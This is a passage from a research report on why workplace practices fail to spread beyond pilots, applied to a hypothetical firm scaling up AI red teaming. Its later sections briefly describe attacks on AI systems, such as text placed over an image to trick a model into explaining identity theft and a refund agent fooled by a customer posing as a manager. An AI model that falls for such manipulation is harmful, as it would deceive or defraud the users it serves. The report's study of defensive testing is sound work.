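Directors and plant managers told the researchers why they had dropped each practice. They attributed 59% of the losses at the treatment plants to the arrival of a new plant manager. Across all the plants, they attributed 29% to directors becoming too busy with other business, and said firms had decided that about a third of the abandoned practices were not worth keeping. These explanations may be wrong, but the scores also show that treatment plants with a new manager lost significantly more practices than the others. In the American city trials, by contrast, the departure of the original staff made no clear difference.

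Plants often stopped displaying written procedures and holding daily meetings about faults in the cloth, but none stopped servicing machines preventively or recording faults by type once they had started. Plants were also more likely to drop practices that had been rare before the trial.

Like the daily meetings, red teaming requires busy people to keep making time for it. If team leads in the invented firm stay for two years on average, its 40 teams will get about 20 new leads a year. None of them will have seen the pilot, and each could decide that the specialists' visits are not worth the time. The Indian trial covered only 17 firms, so its exact percentages are uncertain, but a change of team lead is still a sensible time to check whether red teaming is continuing.

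### When the people doing the work lose by it

The Indian directors could keep the extra profit. In another randomised trial, the owners stood to gain but their workers did not. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin and colleagues (2017) invented a way of cutting football panels that wasted less material, and gave it to a randomly chosen group of football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Nearly all of these firms would have saved money by using it, but after 15 months few had adopted it.

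The researchers suspected that the firms' pay system was the cause. Cutters usually earned a fixed amount per piece, and the new method slowed them down, at least at first, so they risked losing pay while the owner kept the savings on material. Some workers misled owners about how useful the technology was.

To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment among the firms that had received the technology. At some of these firms, they offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the technology competently. Adoption rose significantly, although the bonus was small compared with what a firm could save. The bonus may have worked partly by giving the owner a chance to watch a skilled worker use the new method, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the money.

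Engineers who are judged on their release dates are in a similar position to the cutters. If red teaming adds two weeks to a release, the team misses its target, while the company avoids the harm a serious flaw would cause. The engineers would therefore have a reason to tell their managers that the specialists find only trivial problems, whether or not they believed it.

A profitable trial can also fail to spread without such an obvious conflict. Cho and Rust (2010), in *The Flat Rental Puzzle*, studied a car-rental company that charged the same daily rate for older cars as for newer ones and sold its cars early. They calculated that it could earn more by keeping cars longer and renting out the older ones at a discount. The company tried the discounts at a few locations and revenue there increased, but no other location adopted them. Managers may have feared that older cars would damage the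 company's reputation, and a short trial might not reveal such damage. There may also have been nobody responsible for extending the discounts to other locations.

### Pilot plants and the rest of the firm

In the 1960s and 1970s, several large companies set up plants or departments in which small groups of workers organised much of their own work. Managers often hoped the rest of the company would follow. Richard Walton examined eight companies with such pilots in *The Diffusion of New Work Structures* (1975). The pilots had generally started well, but the new arrangements spread widely only at Volvo.

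Walton found several reasons why pilots did not spread to other plants. Some pilots deteriorated before anyone could copy them. Some companies never settled whether other plants should copy the exact arrangements or only the general idea. Senior managers did not always support the change, unions sometimes opposed it, and supervisors feared that self-managing groups would make their own jobs unnecessary.

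A pilot's success could also discourage imitation. The managers of a successful pilot received attention and praise, which their colleagues resented. A manager who copied them would get less credit for succeeding, because the idea was no longer new, and more blame for failing, because someone else had already made it work. If the invented firm's chief executive keeps praising the three pilot teams, the other 37 team leads may become less willing to follow them. Eight case studies cannot establish which of these reasons mattered most, but they show that a good result at one plant was rarely enough to get others to adopt the change.

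A pilot plant can also be hard to copy because of its staff. *Stifling Innovation and Change* describes a company, Gardner, that chose the manager of a new plant partly because he was interested in giving workers more say and had experience doing so. He then recruited a human resources manager who shared his views. An established plant has to make the same change with the managers it already has. Cole reports in *The Macropolitics of Organizational Change* that most American companies that redesigned jobs in the 1970s did so in new plants and achieved very little in established ones.

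For *Creating Long-Term Organizational Change*, Goodman and Dean (1982) visited nine private and public organisations that were four or five years into a major change. Most of the programmes had set up self-managing work groups or regular problem-solving meetings, and most had succeeded for a time. The researchers spent 25 to 30 hours interviewing people at each organisation. At five of the nine, no more than about a third of the people they interviewed were still working in the new way.

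All nine organisations trained their staff thoroughly at the start, but none gave later hires comparable training. As the original staff left, fewer of the remaining staff knew how the new system worked or why the organisation had introduced it. Hardly any organisation had a way to notice this decline, so nobody acted to stop it.

In Goodman and Dean's study, programmes that had started in one part of an organisation spread little, and people elsewhere disliked them or worked against them. In an earlier study by Goodman, a programme that failed to spread beyond its first group came to seem inappropriate and did not last even in that group. This suggests that a company that leaves a pilot running in isolation while it waits for more data may lose the pilot. However, Goodman and Dean were looking for patterns in nine varied cases, and some programmes may have failed to spread because they were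 already in trouble.

Resistance from supervisors may help explain why similar ideas did better in some countries than in others. Cole compares Japan, Sweden and the United States between 1960 and 1980. Japanese companies set up quality circles, small groups of workers who met for about an hour a week to solve production problems. Supervisors usually led the circles, so the change posed little threat to them. By the late 1970s, surveys suggested that about half of Japanese firms with more than 30 employees involved small groups in some decisions. Swedish reformers openly challenged supervisors' authority, met more opposition from middle managers and achieved less change. Cole gives more weight to the attitudes of national business and union leaders and to the labour market than to supervisors' resistance. A comparison of three countries cannot separate these causes.

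Companies still had trouble spreading new work practices beyond a few teams after the period Walton and Cole studied. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Efforts to Implement High Involvement Work Practices Fail* summarises research by Pil and MacDuffie, who found that few companies had introduced the best of these practices throughout the organisation.

### Automated testing at Google

At Google, automated testing spread from one team to nearly all teams. In automated testing, engineers write short programs that check whether their software does what it should. Until 2005, most testing at Google was manual, if engineers tested at all.

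At one point, more than 80% of the Google search server team's releases contained faults that affected users, and the team had to withdraw them. According to Bender's *Testing Overview*, the team's technical leader then required tests for all new code. Within a year, the number of emergency releases had fallen by half, although engineers were making more changes than ever.

A group of volunteers called the Testing Grouplet then tried to persuade the rest of the company. Mediratta's *Testing on the Toilet* describes them as engineers who campaigned in their spare time, at a company with ten developers for every tester. They considered asking senior managers to make testing compulsory, but decided against it because they thought an order about how to write software would go against Google's culture and slow the change down.

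Some of their early ideas failed, such as weekly beer parties, which were fun but reached too few people. An hour-long class on automated testing, which every new engineer took from 2005, worked much better. The teachers presented testing as normal practice at Google, although it was not yet. The new engineers started writing tests and asked colleagues who didn't write them why not. Google was growing so fast that within a year or two the engineers who had taken the class outnumbered those who had not.

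For existing teams, the volunteers created a five-level certification scheme. At the first level, a team had to take basic steps such as measuring how much of its code the tests covered and identifying unreliable tests. At the fifth, tests had to cover everything the software did. A team could move up a level in about three months, which suited Google's planning cycle. An internal web page displayed every team's level, and teams began to compete. The scheme had helped more than 1,500 projects by 2015, when Google replaced it with software that scores projects automatically.

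Engineers also needed testing to be quick. Bland (2012) writes in *Tools* that the knowledge and tools that spread through Google removed the excuse "I don't have time to test". The whole change took about five years, according to the Meetup abstract of Bland's talk *The Rainbow of Death, driving automated test adoption at Google*.

Testing at Google is no longer really voluntary. Another engineer has to review every code change, and Bender considers it reasonable for the reviewer to block a change that has no tests. The campaign began with one team's rule, spread by persuasion and ended with something close to a rule for everyone, so a firm that copies only the persuasion would be copying only part of what Google did.

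All of this evidence comes from people inside Google, and there was no comparison group. Bender acknowledges that testing has become more common across the industry, which means many engineers would have brought the habit with them anyway. The search team's improvement may also be partly a recovery from an unusually bad period. Even where teams had tests, some engineers skipped them when they were slow or unreliable.

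### The posters

The campaign's best-known method was a series of one-page posters called *Testing on the Toilet*, which volunteers began putting up in Google's toilets in 2006. Each poster gave engineers a piece of advice they could use straight away. Later posters covered other subjects, including tools useful to engineers, which made it possible to measure the posters' effect.

Murphy-Hill, Smith and colleagues, in *Do Developers Discover New Tools On The Toilet?* (2019), used Google's daily counts of each tool's users. Twelve posters, each about a different tool, had enough data. For each tool, the researchers estimated how many people would have used it without the poster, based on the tool's own use over the previous six months and the use of more than 10,000 other tools. They then compared this estimate with actual use in the three weeks after the poster appeared.

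Use of 11 of the 12 tools rose significantly. The smallest rise was 26%, or about one extra user a day. The largest percentage rise was 5,233%, for a tool that hardly anyone had used before, and it gained only 28 daily users. The largest gain in daily users was 264, for a program that automatically repeats tests when an engineer changes the code.

These figures probably make posters look a little more reliable than they are. The researchers left out six posters because the tools they advertised never reached ten daily users, before or after the poster went up. This was reasonable, since such small numbers are hard to analyse, but it would also exclude any poster that failed to interest people in an obscure tool.

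Three tools that engineers could use every day kept their new users, while use of three others that they needed only occasionally rose sharply and then fell. Tools that took a long time to set up gained few users. Volunteers put the posters up unevenly, and only 47% of the people surveyed at Google's headquarters said they usually saw one.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues expected posters to get people to try a tool, but not to keep them using it. The invented firm could reasonably use posters to tell engineers about an automated safety evaluation they can start with one command. It should expect much less from a poster about red teaming, because a team needs two specialists and two weeks to try it.

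### Microsoft's security mandate

In 2004, after attackers had repeatedly exploited flaws in its software, Microsoft made a set of security practices mandatory for products that were likely to face attack, such as those that connect to the internet or handle personal data. Lipner and Howard (2005), who both worked on security at Microsoft, describe the process in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*.

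Engineers had to take security training. During design, each product team had to work out how someone might attack the product, and later check its code with tools that look for known kinds of mistake. A central security team did a final security review of each product before release. It also gave each product team an adviser who could help long before the review.

Microsoft reported fewer serious security flaws in early products that had gone through such a process than in their previous versions. Like the original Michigan study, this is only a before-and-after comparison, and new versions differ from old ones in many ways.

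Comparing Google with Microsoft doesn't show whether persuasion works better than compulsion, because the two companies were spreading different practices for different reasons. Google's volunteers could tell engineers that tests would save them hours of looking for faults in their own code. A security flaw in Windows mostly harms the people and businesses that use it, so a product team gains less from preventing one. That is a good reason to expect persuasion to work less well for security, though nobody has tried both approaches on similar teams in the same company.

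Microsoft's approach also took more resources than issuing an order. If the invented firm makes red teaming compulsory, it will need advisers and reviewers like Microsoft's. Otherwise, 40 teams will have to do red teaming when only a few of them know how.

### Coding agents at Microsoft

More recent data from Microsoft show how new tools spread among engineers who could mostly choose whether to use them. In early 2026 the company offered its engineers Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Copilot CLI, from Microsoft-owned GitHub. Both are coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with limited supervision. Engineers control them by typing instructions into a command line, a text-only window.

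In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used company records to follow tens of thousands of engineers for about four months. To study who took up an agent, they looked only at Copilot CLI and excluded engineers who had access to Claude Code. Engineers counted as continuing users if they used the tool on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with their first use.

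The table shows how the odds of each outcome changed, after the researchers had allowed for differences between divisions and weeks and for the other factors they measured:

| Engineer's situation | Compared with | Odds of first use | Odds of continued use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used the tool recently | None had | +216% | +66% |
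| Their own manager had used it recently | Manager had not | +82% | +22% |
| Had used GitHub's older coding assistant on more than 60 days in the previous three months | Had not used it | +83% | 12% to 15% lower |
| Had submitted two or more code changes a week | Had submitted none | +34% | +31% |

A change in odds can sound larger than the change in probability. If 5% of engineers with no such colleagues tried the tool in a given week, odds 216% higher would mean about 14% of those with many such colleagues did. These percentages are illustrative, since the odds do not show what share of Microsoft's engineers took up the tool.

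Engineers also had 54% higher odds of trying the tool when at least a quarter of the colleagues who regularly reviewed their code had used it. Seniority and years at the company mattered much less than what their colleagues were doing.

The data cannot show that engineers were copying one another. People who work together often have similar tasks and tastes, so they might have adopted the tool at about the same time without influencing each other. Managers who used the tool may also have told their teams to use it. To separate these possibilities, the invented firm could randomly choose some team leads to try a new safety tool first, then compare how many people in their teams and in other teams go on to try it.

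First use alone is not enough to judge a rollout. Engineers who already used the older coding assistant were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to continue using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest this was because they had a familiar alternative to return to. Teams that already run many automated safety tests might likewise welcome one visit from red-teaming specialists and then decide that their own tests are enough.

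Two weeks is also a short time to judge whether people will keep using a tool. Soon after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences and move them to Copilot CLI. The engineers' use of Claude Code depended on the company's licensing decisions, however useful they found it.

Engineers who adopted either agent had an immediate reason to keep using it. In the months after the rollout, early adopters completed about 24% more code changes than the researchers estimated they would have without the agents. The increase did not clearly fade during the study. Engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and a count of code changes doesn't measure their quality. The researchers acknowledge that they worked for a company that sells one of the tools. Still, engineers who finish more work will probably notice and tell colleagues.

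### Private and shared benefits

An engineer who learns to use a coding agent gets much of the benefit, whereas safety testing mostly protects customers and other people outside the team. Economists call a benefit that goes to people other than those who do the work a positive externality, and they expect people to do too little of that work if the choice is left to them.

The company studies differ in how closely the costs and benefits fell on the same people:

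| Practice | Who had to change their work | Who gained most | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory management in India | Directors and plant managers | The families that owned the firms | Directors copied it to their other plants |
| A new way of cutting footballs in Pakistan | Cutters and printers | The firms' owners | Few firms adopted it until researchers offered workers a bonus |
| Automated testing at Google | Engineers | Those engineers, and others who later changed the same code | It spread over about five years |
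| Security practices at Microsoft | Product teams | Mainly customers | The company made it compulsory |
| Coding agents at Microsoft | Engineers | Largely the same engineers | Use spread among people who worked near one another |

These five cases differ in too many other ways to prove that private benefit decides whether a practice spreads. The football trial comes closest, because the researchers changed the workers' reward at randomly chosen firms and adoption rose. Private benefit is also not enough by itself, since the car-rental company did not extend a profitable change beyond a few locations.

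Automated testing falls between the other practices. Google's engineers share most of their code, so a fault in one team's work can quickly cause trouble for another. Missing tests would hurt colleagues, who can complain or refuse to approve a change. A customer who might receive dangerous advice from the invented firm's chatbot has no such influence over the chatbot team, and may never learn that it skipped a test.

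People sometimes copy their colleagues' use of tools that protect others. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite surveys by Witschey and colleagues about tools that help developers find security flaws. Developers who could see their peers using these tools were more likely to use them, and this was the strongest predictor the surveys found. The surveys relied on developers' own reports, but the results suggest that visible use could help safety practices spread, and not only coding tools.

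The benefits of a safety practice would probably be harder for colleagues to see, though. Engineers can see a colleague getting work done faster with a coding agent, but when a neighbouring team takes part in red teaming, they may see a late release and a long list of faults to fix. They won't see the accident that the testing prevented. Team leads who talk to one another could therefore spread reluctance as easily as enthusiasm.

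The invented firm can change some of these incentives. It could pay the specialists from a central budget and add the testing time to each team's schedule, so that agreeing to red teaming does not make a lead miss a target. It could also judge leads partly on the serious flaws that customers report after release. Paying teams for every flaw found before release would be riskier, because they could earn more by reporting trivial flaws or leaving easy ones for the testers to find.

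## Interviews and company accounts of AI red teaming and evaluation

Experiments like the football trial are very rare in research on AI safety work, and outsiders seldom get to watch that work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of 22 AI practitioners, attributes this to secrecy, since companies usually red team in confidential settings and universities tend to keep their red teaming private until they publish. Researchers therefore mostly interview the people who do it. People often remember their work as tidier than it was, so the interview questions in this study centred on datasets and articles that the participants had released. This probably made the answers more accurate, but it would tend to leave out testers whose findings never leave the company.

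### Red teamers in China

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with people who did. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the counts they report cover the other 15.

Red teaming usually came late. Eleven participants described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then a serious flaw can mean redesigning the product and missing the release date, so managers have a reason to hope the testers find little. One tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that the red team should let the blue team (the group defending the system) win to avoid trouble later.

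Another tester worked on weather-prediction software. The red team got in through a back door and paused the sensors connected to the AI system. Managers were at first amused by the testers' false disaster warnings and thought of using them to promote the product, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The team disabled the features that the attacks depended on, but the defenders could not repair the flaw that had let the testers in.

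Some organisations tested for little more than what a regulator might punish. One participant helped test a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. At a social media company, four team members each monitored part of a similar list, and their meetings covered nothing else. A system can pass a keyword test and still give dangerous advice in ordinary words. A participant at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

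Knowing the developers also narrowed what red teamers tested. One participant said that red teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for the faults that this training suggested, which the developers had prepared for. In another project, a manager told testers to skip attacks already described online because the engineers would have fixed those, but nobody seems to have checked. Working closely with developers had advantages too. At some companies the same people attacked the system, located the fault and suggested a repair, so a finding was less likely to get lost between teams.

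Eleven of the 15 participants had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One said that it often takes a person to recognise harmful content. In a partial exception, a tester who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation used ChatGPT to rewrite a few good examples in many ways, and the rest of the team adopted the method. The interviews took place before the study was published in November 2025, and AI tools have improved quickly, so the complaints about accuracy may be out of date.

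Red teams were often small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to testers who spent their days looking at violent or sexual material. One participant said managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography to women after male testers complained or left. A company that wants to employ dozens of testers for years would have to deal with this strain, or it would keep losing the people it has trained.

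The sample limits what these accounts can show. Five of the 15 participants were university researchers, who do not work to a product team's release dates. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. They were recruited through social networks and then through referrals from other participants. A tester in a first job may not know why a manager stopped an exercise or whether engineers fixed the flaw, and the study includes only the testers' side of these disputes.

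Both stories of managers who wanted the blue team to win came from outsourced testers. Two people are too few to show that outsourced testers face more pressure than employees. But their experience suggests that the invented firm could not make its testers independent just by hiring them from outside, because it would still be paying them and could tell them to stop.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

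More interview evidence exists on what companies call responsible AI, which is work to make AI systems fair, safe, private and accountable. Red teaming is part of this work.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, report 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. The interviewees' colleagues were generally friendly and said they wanted to help, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, senior managers set launch dates with investors in mind, and a team that agreed with a concern might still say it had no time to address it. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model. Staff who joined a project at the design stage had a much better experience because the team could still change direction easily.

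Metrics were a second obstacle. Companies judged teams on figures such as revenue and monthly users, but had no such figure for harm prevented. An intern at a company that depended on users' attention had to find evidence that leaving a risky feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it, and he never saw strong enough evidence. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring how well a model worked for different groups of people, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no agreed answer.

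Reorganisations made both problems worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on engineers and managers who knew and trusted them, and a reorganisation could scatter those people across the company.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, show how much responsible-AI work once depended on individuals. In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations. Eleven did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. The interviewees said their organisations most often acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. The outcome of a dispute often depended on whom a person knew.

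Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He explained that small teams could not keep auditing every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He added that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large firms about responsible AI. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

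Six replies from personal contacts cannot show how well known these teams are. The main sample is also biased, since the researchers approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Unhappy staff may have been more willing to talk, or more afraid to, so it is hard to know whether the interviews make companies look worse or better than they are.

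### What has changed since the early interviews

Companies have hired many more people for this work since 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Early studies mostly described improvised efforts by a few advocates. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialist jobs, written policies, regular fairness tests and internal audits. In some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

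More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies still give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff say their teams are too small and their schedules so short that they can only check a system superficially. Some fear that their reviews are becoming a box-ticking exercise. Practitioners say they are most successful at getting resources when the work takes little effort, customers ask for it, it protects the company's long-term profits or a regulation requires it.

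Several papers may describe the same few large firms, so the number of papers doesn't measure how many companies have a problem. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers, and only two reported a controlled experiment. Only nine included participants from Asia, which makes the Chinese study useful despite its small size. Recruitment could explain part of the improvement since 2023, because researchers now have more full-time specialists to interview than they did in 2019.

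### Decoupling

Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap that often opens when an organisation adopts a policy to satisfy outsiders. Ali and colleagues distinguish two forms, following the organisational researchers Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell. In policy-practice decoupling, staff do not carry out the policy. In means-ends decoupling, they carry it out but it does little to achieve its purpose.

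If the invented firm announces that specialists will red team every release, but 15 of the 40 teams never book them, its practice does not match its policy. The firm could discover this by comparing its release records with the specialists' timesheets. If all 40 teams book the specialists, but each team lead gives them a list of forbidden words and lets them test nothing else, the timesheets would show full compliance. The firm would then be following its policy without achieving the policy's purpose, as Ontario's operating theatres may have done.

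Bromley and Powell expect means-ends decoupling where results are hard to measure and where the new practice has little to do with an organisation's main business. Both conditions apply to AI safety work in a company that depends on releasing products. Decoupling can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. The product teams in the American interviews mostly supported the ethics staff, and each decision to launch first and deal with a concern later may have seemed reasonable.

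Even a company that did everything well could not fully establish a model's safety through red teaming. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) compares the problem to testing ordinary software. A program with 30 yes-or-no choices in a row has 2<sup>30</sup> possible paths, more than a billion, and testers can try only a small sample. To estimate how reliable the whole program is, they have to assume something about how faults are distributed among the untested paths. Testers of a language model have the same difficulty with a far larger range of possible requests, so a test that finds no flaws does not prove that the model is safe.

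A company therefore overstates its evidence if it tells customers that a product is safe because it has been red teamed. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) accept that red teaming can be useful but say that treating it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". The invented firm would be more accurate if it stated how long the specialists tested, what they tried and which known flaws remain.

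### What Microsoft and Google report

Microsoft's and Google's own accounts describe well-established central teams. Microsoft says in a summary for business leaders that its AI red team has tested more than 100 generative AI products since 2018. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, the team's 2025 paper covers 80 operations since 2021. Of the products in those operations, 45% were apps and features, 24% were models on their own, and the rest were plugins and AI assistants.

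Several of Microsoft's lessons are reasons to test whole products. A model that sometimes invents facts does little damage when it helps with creative writing but could do serious harm when it summarises patients' records. In another Microsoft example, attackers could exploit an AI video application through an outdated piece of video software, without attacking the model. The team also found that simple attacks on a complete system were more likely to succeed than complex ones aimed only at the model. One such simple attack is to place text over an image to trick a model into explaining how to commit identity theft.

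Google's team came to a similar view. Daniel Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, and his co-author Rosenblatt write in *How Google Does It* (2026) that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only after a company has built a model into a product and given it the ability to act. If they are right, the invented firm cannot test one shared model and apply the result to all 40 products. A model that is safe in the chatbot may be unsafe in the refund system, where it can pay out money.

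Google's testers begin an exercise by deciding who the attacker is, what that person can do and what they want. They then work out the steps the attacker would take. For attacks that need access to Google's internal systems, the AI specialists work with the company's older security red team, which can break in first. The testers may attack only systems that Google's parent company owns and manages, may not bribe or threaten anyone, and must use invented accounts so that they never touch customers' data. They keep a detailed log of what they do. Afterwards, they compare it with what the defenders noticed and send an account of the attack to the teams concerned.

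These accounts are good evidence of how a capable team can work, and a firm starting its own team could copy much of the method. They are poor evidence of how much of each company's output gets this treatment. More than 100 products would be nearly all of Microsoft's AI products if it had released 110 in that time, and a tenth of them if it had released 1,000. Google gives no number at all. An outsider would need to know several other things to judge either programme:

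- how the company chooses which products to test, and how long it spends on each
- how many serious flaws the testers find
- what share of these the product teams fix, and how many they fix before release
- how often a finding delays or stops a release
- how many serious flaws come to light later in products that the testers have examined

The share of findings fixed matters most, but a red team's own history may contain little about it. Microsoft describes red teaming as a first step, after which the company measures, manages and governs the risks. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not carry out. Such refusals are therefore a common experience, but the survey does not show what share of recommendations organisations rejected, since an auditor with one rejected recommendation out of 50 would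 count towards the 80%.

Companies have good reason to keep the details of unrepaired flaws secret, but they could publish the share of flaws they have repaired without helping attackers. They also have commercial reasons to present their programmes well. Microsoft's summary mentions the safety of its Copilot assistant, and Google's article appeared on the website of its cloud business.

These accounts don't contradict the Chinese interviews, because they come from people in different positions. Senior staff at Microsoft and Google, two of the world's richest companies, were explaining their methods, whereas the interviewees were mostly young testers elsewhere talking about their frustrations. Microsoft and Google may well protect their testers better than smaller firms do, but their published accounts do not include the testimony from junior staff or the figures that would confirm it.

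### Staffing three arrangements

A company expanding beyond a pilot has to decide who will do the testing. It could put all its specialists in one central team, train testers in each product team, or run shared automated tests on every release and save the specialists for the riskiest ones.

At four specialist-weeks per release, the invented firm's pilot took 12 specialist-weeks a month, and testing all 40 monthly releases would take 160. A month has about 4.33 weeks (52 / 12), so the work for all 40 teams would occupy:

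160 / 4.33 ≈ 37 people

Thirty-seven people would be enough only if none of them ever took a holiday or attended a course. If each specialist spends a total of four weeks a year on holidays and courses, that leaves 48 working weeks, and the firm needs 40 people, as in the earlier estimate.

For the third arrangement, suppose the firm judges 8 of the 40 monthly releases to be high-risk. Specialists test these 8 and another 2 that the firm picks at random from the remaining 32.

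| Arrangement | Testing time a month | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with three teams | 12 weeks | About 3 specialists |
| One central team for all 40 | 160 weeks | About 37 specialists, or 40 with time off |
| Two trained testers in each product team | 160 weeks | 80 engineers, each for a little under half their time |
| Automated tests for all 40, specialists for 10 | 40 weeks | About 9 specialists, or 10 with time off, and perhaps 3 engineers to maintain the tests |

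The number of high-risk releases and the figure of three maintenance engineers are guesses. If 16 releases were high-risk, the last arrangement would need 18 specialists instead of 10.

### One central team

A central team can apply one definition of a serious flaw to every product. Its members see many systems, so when a trick works on the chatbot, they can try it on the refund system the next day. Their pay and promotion need not depend on any product's release date. Specialists can also learn from one another, and the team can employ people with rare skills, such as knowledge of medicine or a less common language, who would not have enough work on a single product team.

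The main weakness is capacity. Microsoft's 80 operations since 2021 average roughly 20 a year, although the yearly number probably rose. The invented firm has 480 releases a year. The comparison is rough because Microsoft's operations may have been much larger than a two-week test, but it suggests that even a very rich company does not have specialists fully examine every release.

If the firm hired only 10 specialists, they could fully test 10 releases a month. They would test each product once every four months, and three of every four releases would go out without specialist testing. A flaw that engineers introduced just after a test could reach customers and stay in the product for months. The firm would be tempted to shorten each test instead, which would hide the shortage of specialists without fixing it.

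Another weakness is that central specialists work at a distance from product teams. They have to learn how each product works before they can attack it well, and product managers may not know they exist. They also tend to arrive late, when changes are expensive. The firm could reduce this problem if a specialist spent half a day with each team at the design stage, as Microsoft's security advisers did with its product teams. For 40 teams, that would take 20 days a month, or about one extra person.

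### Testers inside each product team

Testers who belong to a product team already know the product, can raise problems at the design stage, and can follow a flaw until someone fixes it. They also stay with the team instead of leaving after two weeks, which makes it easier for testing to become routine.

This arrangement saves no work if the tests stay the same length. It moves 160 weeks of testing from a central budget to the product teams, where managers can quietly cut it. Two engineers who must do two weeks of testing each month will also have a launch date to meet and features to finish. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which presents a red-teaming tool, notes that in industry red teaming competes for time and attention within release cycles.

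Skill is also likely to vary more. According to *PersonaTeaming*, companies increasingly spread red teaming among policy analysts, subject experts and product managers, who may know little about how people attack a model. The firm would have to train 80 engineers at the start and then, if they stayed in the role for two years on average, about 40 replacements a year. As the childhood obesity trials showed, a practice can lose much of its effect when less experienced people take over from experts.

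The most serious risk is that embedded testers lose their independence from the manager responsible for the release. Even an honest tester may share the developers' assumptions about how people will use the product, as the Chinese participants found. The firm could make embedded testers report to the head of safety, who would also decide their pay. It could also make pairs of teams exchange testers for every fourth release, since a tester from the payments team may find a working attack on the chatbot that its own engineers consider silly.

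### Shared automated tests and specialists for the riskiest releases

Automated tests can check every release in the same way, and teams are likely to keep running them if they are part of the existing release gate. Once a specialist has found that the refund system approves a claim when a customer pretends to be a manager, an engineer can write a hundred variations of that request and run them every month. The specialists can then spend their time on releases where a mistake would do the most harm. Microsoft similarly recommends using automation to help the red team test more, while people set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and judge subtle harms.

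Existing tests may not cover a new risk, such as the voice imitation that red teamers found in GPT-4o. A team can also adjust its product until it passes those tests without making it safer in general. The keyword lists in China are an extreme case of this, since both the testers and the developers could know in advance which words mattered.

People can also misread the results. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. In the invented firm, a team lead might approve a release because it passed 98% of its tests, even though one of the failed tests showed that strangers could empty customers' accounts. The test report should therefore list each serious failure separately, along with who has to decide about it.

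This arrangement also depends on sorting releases correctly. If product teams rate their own risk, they can avoid two weeks of specialist testing by calling a release routine. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with a better system, in which every product had to be assessed early in development and a committee reviewed sensitive uses. The firm could set simple rules that teams cannot dispute, such as treating any release as high-risk if it uses a new model or lets the AI system spend money or handle health information.

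The two randomly chosen releases are a check on both the rules and the automated tests. Suppose that a quarter of the supposedly low-risk releases contain a serious flaw that the automated tests miss and a specialist would find. Over three months the specialists examine six such releases, and the chance that all six are free of these flaws is:

0.75<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.18

With two random checks a month, the firm would therefore have about an 82% chance of discovering the problem within three months. If only one release in 20 had such a flaw, the chance would be about 26%, and the firm might need a year or more to notice.

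The last of the three arrangements seems the most practical for a firm with 40 monthly releases, because it needs about a third as many full-time staff as a complete central team. None of these studies compares the three directly, so this judgement rests on the staffing figures and on separate accounts of what goes wrong in each arrangement. The last arrangement would fail if the firm kept the specialists only temporarily, because nobody would then write tests for new kinds of flaw, and the automated results could go on looking good while the products changed.

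## How far public-sector findings apply to fast-moving firms

Much of the best evidence about pilots comes from hospitals, schools and city governments. A company that releases AI products every month can install a new tool for all its teams in a day, and its chief executive can order them to use it. It may also reorganise twice in a year and lose customers if a release is late. Some public-sector findings may therefore not apply to such a company, while others may apply more strongly.

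### How different the two sectors are

Boyne (2002), in *Public and Private Management*, used the results of 34 studies to examine the common assumption that government and business work too differently for one to learn much from the other. Theorists had predicted 13 differences, but most of the studies supported only three: public organisations were more bureaucratic, and their managers were less materialistic and less committed to their organisations. Boyne was responding to critics who said business methods would not suit public agencies, but the same differences matter when applying public-sector findings to firms.

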